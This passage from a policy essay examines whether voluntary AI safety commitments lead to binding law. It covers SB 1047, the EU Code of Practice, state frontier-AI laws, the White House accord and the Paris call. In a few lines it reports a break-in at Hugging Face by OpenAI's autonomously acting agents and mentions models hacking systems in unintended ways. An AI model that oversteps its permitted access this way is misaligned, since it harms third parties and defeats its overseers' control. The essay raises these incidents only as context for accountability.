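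The other companies were divided. Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and xAI supported it. OpenAI agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test its models in the same month as its letter against the bill. It could thus resist one government's demand while cooperating with another, although the agreement also suited its argument that safety was a federal matter.

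Both houses passed the amended bill by about three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not say that any would leave. Alexander found the stated reasons unbelievable and suspected that wealthy donors had influenced him, including the investor Ron Conway, who had reportedly lobbied against the bill. Neither account shows that the predicted exodus changed Newsom's mind.

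The veto also means nobody learned whether companies would have left. California has since passed a milder law and the companies have stayed, but this is weak evidence about stricter demands, because few companies would leave over requirements close to their existing practice.

### Refusing to sign the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice provides a better test, because a company that refuses to sign it must still comply with the AI Act. Companies won concessions during the drafting, but some still refused to sign. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

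Meta's refusal did not start a wider boycott. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which apply to all general-purpose models (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). So four of the five companies usually called frontier developers accepted the demands most relevant to catastrophic risk.

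Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That was an exaggeration, since Meta had just refused, but the law did make refusal less attractive.

Meta refused to sign but did not leave the EU. GovAI studied releases by Meta and three other companies and found no public model that any of them had delayed or withheld from the EU between January and May 2026. The study ends too early to be conclusive, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 but regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Meta may be less willing to stay once it faces a fine.

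This is more reassuring for governments that make demands under a law than for summit organisers, who have no law to enforce when a company refuses to sign. Organisers can more reasonably fear losing signatures, and that fear gives them a reason to weaken the text.

### Access during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Evaluators worry most about losing access to models. No developer is publicly known to have ended a testing agreement because a government or an evaluator asked for too much. The best available evidence on whether stricter demands would drive developers away comes from a dispute in which the government wanted fewer safeguards.

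In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the government six months to phase out Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". By May two lawsuits were unresolved, but Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI and still gave it early access to models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

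The government did more than Anthropic to strain their relationship. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up his equity in the company and moved across the country to lead CAISI, but the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

Anthropic may have continued voluntary testing for reasons that would not apply to another company or another dispute. Its leaders value safety testing, and stopping it would have helped their opponents portray the company as a security risk. Their dispute was with the Pentagon, whereas CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The company also had something the government wanted, as the newsletter AI Central reports that several federal agencies sought access to its Mythos model after the designation. The White House was considering compulsory reviews before release, and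 a company that ended voluntary testing might have hastened them. Most importantly, nobody in this dispute was asking Anthropic for stricter safety measures. A company that keeps cooperating despite government hostility over weapons might still refuse to let a tester delay a launch.

Other evidence suggests that developers value government testers. Ritchie and colleagues report that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to preserve the US AI Safety Institute when its future was uncertain. But that institute could not compel them to do anything. Some British experts argue that making the UK's AISI a regulator would damage its collaboration with developers, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest in response that AISI might remain separate and advise a new regulator. An engineer might be more cautious with a tester who can fine her employer, but the separation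 may not reassure her much, because the new regulator would also need AISI's findings.

### Money against regulation

Developers and their investors have openly spent heavily to oppose politicians who want to regulate them, which is one kind of withdrawal. Relations soured quickly over SB 1047. Wiener exchanged public letters with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

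The 2026 elections drew much more money. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Conway. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to its own campaign group. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early pledges are not final totals, but they show that opponents of regulation in the industry could heavily outspend the one frontier developer funding supporters of regulation.

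The spending also weakens voluntary agreements, because companies offer more when they expect a law. In the earlier invented example, the developer would pay up to 43 for a pledge that cut the chance of a law from 60 to 30 per cent. If campaign spending had already cut that chance to 40 per cent, the developer would pay only about 14 for a pledge that brought it down to 30.

Milder demands probably would not have prevented this. Wiener's amendments won over Anthropic but not OpenAI, Google or Meta, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed even rules that exempted small companies. Resistance can also lead advocates to seek stricter rules. After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned that they would join unions and critics of the technology industry to seek a much broader law. Alexander added that the fight had shown socialists that people worried about AI catastrophe would stand up to technology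 companies. Companies therefore also have some reason to preserve advocates' goodwill.

Some developers were themselves asking for binding rules. Amodei did so in June 2026, and Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI pushed for mandatory national safety rules. If a developer publicly requests a requirement, fear of losing its goodwill is a poor reason for advocates not to request it too.

A company can support regulation in general and still fight the particular bill that would apply to it. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI opposed California's bill but said it supported federal rules. National rules may also replace stricter state ones. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* describes a White House framework that asks Congress to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the framework.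 A trade group does not necessarily speak for every member on every point, so legislators should ask each company which requirements it would accept, and whether it would accept them in addition to state law.

### Why the absence of departures proves less than it seems

In none of these cases did a frontier developer leave a jurisdiction over safety rules. This does not show that stricter demands would not drive developers away, because legislators and advocates choose their demands partly by guessing what companies will tolerate. Suppose officials consider ten possible demands but propose only seven, fearing that a developer would leave over the three strictest. The developer would stay whether that fear was correct or it would have accepted all ten.

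CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest American proposals for regulating frontier models failed, while more moderate ones became law. The laws that passed were the ones least likely to drive companies away.

Threats are not much more informative, because a company can make one and withdraw it two days later without losing anything. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer would leave. Suppose also that developers that would leave always threaten to, and that 80 per cent of those that would stay make the same threat. After hearing the threat, the official should raise her estimate only to about 12 per cent, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12. If bluffing were risky enough that only 20 per cent of the developers that would stay tried it, the same threat would raise her estimate to about 36 per cent.

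A policymaker judging a company's threat to leave could look for preparations that cost money, such as moving staff, ending leases or turning away customers. Delaying a profitable product in Europe is stronger evidence than writing a letter, provided the product was ready. She should also ask which provision would make the company leave and what change would make it stay. Anthropic's requests over SB 1047 gave Wiener changes he could negotiate, which the prediction that engineers would leave did not.

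The EU's new power to enforce the AI Act offers the best chance to learn more. Researchers could extend GovAI's comparison beyond August 2026 and check whether delays increase more in the EU than in Britain, which has similar data protection law but no equivalent of the Act. They could separate Meta from the companies that signed the Code, and text models from image and video models. If Meta withheld its models after a demand for better risk assessment, that would be much stronger evidence that strict demands drive developers away than anything companies did before enforcement began. If it paid a fine, complied and stayed, officials elsewhere could ask for more with some confidence that developers would stay, at least in large markets.

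Testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI could produce their own evidence about how developers respond to requests for access. They could publish, without naming companies, how often they asked for longer access, versions without safeguards or a check of the final model, and how often developers agreed. They could then ask for more in some areas and see whether cooperation fell in the others. A developer that refuses an extra week of testing but keeps sharing its models has not ended the relationship.

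## Whether voluntary commitments lead to binding law or replace it

A government may choose not to legislate because it fears driving developers away. A more comfortable reason is that companies have already made voluntary safety commitments. METR, Christiano and Hubinger expected voluntary practice to prepare the way for law, whereas Campos and Akash expected it to give officials an excuse to wait. The Trump administration and some free-market writers are less concerned about either outcome because they think self-regulation works better than law.

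Each of these expectations could hold for some practices and governments. The best example in support of METR's expectation is the safety framework, which began as a company document and which California law now requires.

### How a company document became a legal duty

When Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, no law required a developer to explain how it would handle catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois will join California in requiring this from January 2027.

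| | What it took over | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds and safeguards, as in three companies' policies | A deadline for publishing | Any penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Written frameworks for the most capable models | A regulator that reads them | A duty to sign |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published frameworks | A legal duty to follow them, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Outside audits |
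| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same template as California's | Registration with the state | Outside audits |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | The template of the other two states | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | A duty to pause |

California did the most to change the status of these documents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that ignored its own policy used to risk embarrassment, but the requirement to "implement" the framework now makes this illegal in California. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a bill digest from the California Legislature (2025).

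SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the developer. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". It also wrote that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause illustrates how much discretion developers still have. It came five months after California passed the law, which requires developers to have a framework but did not oblige Anthropic to keep the most demanding part of its own.

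A law that requires developers to carry out whatever they publish could even discourage ambitious promises. Prosecutors could check each specific commitment, so developers' lawyers will prefer "we may consider" to "we will". There is no sign that this incentive explains Anthropic's decision. But legislators who turn companies' own promises into legal duties probably also need to set minimum requirements for what those promises cover, or the promises will get vaguer.

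New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented California's law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law. Two states have now used it, writing into statute a practice that had spread among companies before 2025.

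### What Illinois added

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Developers must update their frameworks every year and cover the risks of models they use only internally. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also stops towns and counties from regulating AI.

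The main novelty of Illinois SB 315 is that, from January 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The law also regulates what the auditor can access, how records are kept and how results are published, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

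An independent compliance audit can establish that a company ran the tests in its framework, but not that those tests were good enough. If the framework is vague, the company may pass easily. The penalties are also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would be less than one day's revenue and is unlikely to outweigh the value of launching a profitable model a week earlier. Bad publicity might still deter violations.

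The delay until 2028 may prevent hurried audits by whoever is available, since few people yet know how to review a developer's safety work from outside. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay also gives developers time to combine their compliance work for the three states.

### How far ahead of practice the law can go

These laws mostly support Karnofsky's claim that it is easier for a law to require what developers already do. All five of the companies usually called frontier developers had published frameworks by the time California required them in SB 53. The stricter SB 1047 had failed a year earlier. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

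Illinois is a partial exception because its legislators went a step beyond existing practice by requiring regular compliance audits. In July 2026 no developer was known to undergo such audits. The closest equivalent was METR's unpaid reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic could stop inviting. The official record describes the bill's sponsors as broadly bipartisan. The step was still modest, and it followed two years in which campaigners, academics and evaluators had argued for outside audits.

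METR had expected developers to promise to hire auditors before the law required it, but Illinois made it a legal duty before most developers had promised. Twelve weeks after Pritzker signed the law, the six companies in the White House accord agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The summer's incidents probably did more than the Illinois law to bring about the accord. But for developers covered by the law, agreeing to some form of outside audit was a smaller concession than it would have been a year earlier.

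Karnofsky's admission that lawmakers have come nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses is still mostly accurate. None of the three states requires a developer to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service, keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated level, or stop training when its safeguards are inadequate. The paperwork that accompanied the promise to stop in the original RSPs is now required by law, which has some value, but the promise itself has not become law anywhere in the United States.

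California moved quickly, making safety frameworks compulsory two years after the first one appeared. In 2023, Campos had asked for an example of an industry that had raised its standards within five years.

It is unclear whether the voluntary frameworks deserve the credit for California's SB 53. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, he convened a working group whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the new bill. California might never have passed a moderate law without the fight over the stricter one. If so, people who demanded more than developers would accept helped bring about a law that most developers could accept. The voluntary frameworks may still have made the compromise easier, because they let legislators see that it was feasible.

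### The argument for leaving it to the companies

Supporters of self-regulation do not regard this slow progress towards law as a success. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the White House accord in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. He thinks companies would still be subject to the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so in his view it could enforce promises that companies make in public.

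President Trump gave a more practical reason, saying that frontier models are very complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (quoted by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He argued that the accord balanced progress with safety, and said he had already seen "tremendous self-policing". House Speaker Mike Johnson gave another reason, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

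A good argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can adopt them faster than legislatures can pass laws. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and by the end of September six companies had agreed on controls against models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Legislatures can rarely respond within three months, and a detailed statute written in 2024 might have required tests that every model now passes. The companies can also start their outside audits immediately, while Illinois must wait until 2028. If the alternative is a bad federal law or no federal law, even a mediocre voluntary arrangement can be worth having.

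But the argument depends on promises that are precise enough to enforce, and the accord's are not. Each company is supposed to have:

- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
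- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies compared the accord's wording with that of the agreements the official used to negotiate. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the controls. The former official pointed out that nobody can prove such a statement false. This criticism is slightly too harsh. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord ends by saying "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise. But a regulator would still have to prove that a company's controls were not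 "robust", a word the accord doesn't define.

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord carries no penalty and does not require companies to publish audit results. The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor and shelve any critical report without breaking the accord. The FTC could act if the company then told customers that the audit had gone well, but not simply because the model was dangerous.

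The administration also may not want the FTC to play this part. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC. Even a willing FTC would usually act too late, and a company that rewrites a promise before breaking it may not have deceived anyone.

Lawsuits might provide some of the missing discipline. On the day of the accord, a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the nonprofit relies on a state computer crime law and cites California's frontier AI law, SB 53, to argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. If the court agrees, SB 53 will have an effect that a voluntary promise to publish the same framework could hardly have had. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that AI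 companies should answer for damage their rogue agents cause. But compensation works poorly for the worst dangers, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Self-regulation therefore seems to be a reasonable way to discover good practice quickly, but it seems poorly suited to dealing with a company that would rather not follow it. Londono's position would be stronger if the signatories published specific promises with dates, along with every audit report, which they could do without any new law.

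### Federal rules that stayed voluntary

In May 2026 the White House was considering mandatory reviews of new models before their release, but the order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary. The administration's voluntary testing agreements with five large developers already gave it access to most leading models. The outcome is consistent with the theory that voluntary cooperation displaces law, but also with the simpler explanation that Trump dislikes regulating AI and would have made the reviews voluntary anyway.

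In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested something more demanding, an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before their release. Securities brokers must join the financial authority to deal with the public, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without such legal backing would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

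The signatories of the accord two weeks later agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the accord did not create the body. OpenAI was also backing a federal bill called FRONTIER in mid-September, but at the end of the month Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to legislation. The Senate reportedly blocked a bill for mandatory reviews on the day of the accord.

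The common date is poor evidence that the accord defeated the bill, since the president's opposition and the disagreements in Congress both predated the accord. Johnson's explanation for the lack of legislation did not depend on the accord either. The effort to legislate also continued, and two members of the House introduced the American AI Security Act six weeks after the accord.

The accord may also have made a refusal to be regulated look like action. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, summarised it as an agreement by the companies "not to be regulated", according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did. They can both be right for now. The accord will have replaced regulation only if nothing follows it, and it is too early to know whether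 anything will.

The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting, but the Hindustan Times reported that none of them signed. A law would have covered every developer of the relevant size, whether or not its chief executive agreed to the terms.

### If Congress overrides the states

The accord could do much more harm to regulation if Congress used it to replace state law. Earlier attempts to override state AI rules failed, but the White House still wants Congress to remove the rules it considers unduly burdensome.

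A voluntary commitment could lead to a binding law that replaces better ones. This would happen if Congress put the accord's four layers into a statute and cancelled the state laws on frontier AI. Unless the statute restored them, the public would lose Illinois's rules on publishing audit results, the deadlines for reporting incidents and the penalties for missing them.

A federal law could also be an improvement. It would cover developers that do no business in California or Illinois, and a national regulator could hire more experts than three states can separately. Legislators can judge a proposal to override state law by comparing its duties with those of the strictest state. If the federal duties are at least as strict, companies gain a single set of rules and the public loses no protection. If the federal duties follow the accord instead, companies also escape any stricter state requirements.

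### Britain's missing bill

Britain is a clearer example of delay, though it is not clear that the pledges caused it. Labour was still promising a binding law when it took office two months after the Seoul commitments, so the party evidently did not think the commitments had made one unnecessary. More than two years later, it has not passed that law.

Besides the fear that companies would leave, AISI's success may explain part of the delay. Ministers already have a respected institute testing new models, so they are under less pressure to obtain a legal right to test them, and they may not want to risk the institute's good relations with developers. If so, AISI's existing access to models did much more to delay the bill than the text signed at Seoul.

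Access is the greatest achievement of the strategy of keeping developers engaged, but it could also discourage legislation. The more useful voluntary testing becomes, the more a government has to lose by putting it at risk. A minister could reduce this conflict by proposing a law that only preserves the access AISI now has. Developers content with the present arrangement would find it hard to justify objecting.

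### The Paris call

Governments and companies tried again on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as initial signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Sakana AI appears only in the earlier list.

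The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both this declaration and the White House accord.

The Paris text is more demanding than the accord in some respects. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to share information about serious incidents and to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible when an AI system does large-scale damage.

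The clause on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could sign this without giving evaluators any more access than before.

The declaration also contains no sanctions and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). His claim is too strong, since most of the Seoul signatories published frameworks without a regulator, though they kept their harder promises less well.

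One passage commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Such standards already exist in the EU. Britain and Canada have no binding standards specifically for frontier models, so until their governments introduce some, companies can keep this promise there without changing their conduct. Officials in those countries could treat the commitment as permission to legislate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have already agreed in principle to obey.

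### Telling cause from sequence

California's law came after the companies' frameworks, and Britain's delay came after the Seoul commitments. Neither sequence establishes what the voluntary commitments caused.

A voluntary commitment helped bring about a law if the law came sooner or required more than it would have without the commitment. Similar wording is weak evidence of this, because legislators who had already decided to act would naturally borrow existing text. A change in the arguments against a bill would be better evidence. Suppose legislators opposed compulsory audits in 2024 as impractical, several developers then paid for audits, and the same legislators voted in favour, citing that experience. Voluntary practice would then have removed an obstacle to the law, as METR hoped.

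If a bill were dropped from the legislative timetable after a summit, and the reason given in official papers was the companies' promises, that would be evidence that voluntary commitments can replace binding law. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't qualify, because his stated objections did not rely on voluntary commitments.

Researchers could also compare bills on subjects that the accord covers with bills on subjects that it doesn't. State legislators are working on both frontier safety and chatbots, and the accord doesn't specifically address chatbots. In a made-up example, 30 per cent of frontier audit bills and 30 per cent of chatbot bills get through committee in the year before the accord. In the year after it, 10 per cent of audit bills and 28 per cent of chatbot bills do. Because the rate for chatbot bills fell by 2 points, the accord might account for about 18 points of the 20-point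 fall for audit bills. The researchers would have to check that lobbyists hadn't concentrated their spending on audit bills at the same time.

The three states will soon provide a more direct test. California and New York could amend their laws to require the audits that Illinois will have from 2028. Five frontier developers have signed the accord, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Their pledge will have helped produce law if they support the amendments because they have already agreed to the substance, but it will have worked as Campos feared if they tell legislators that the accord makes the amendments unnecessary.
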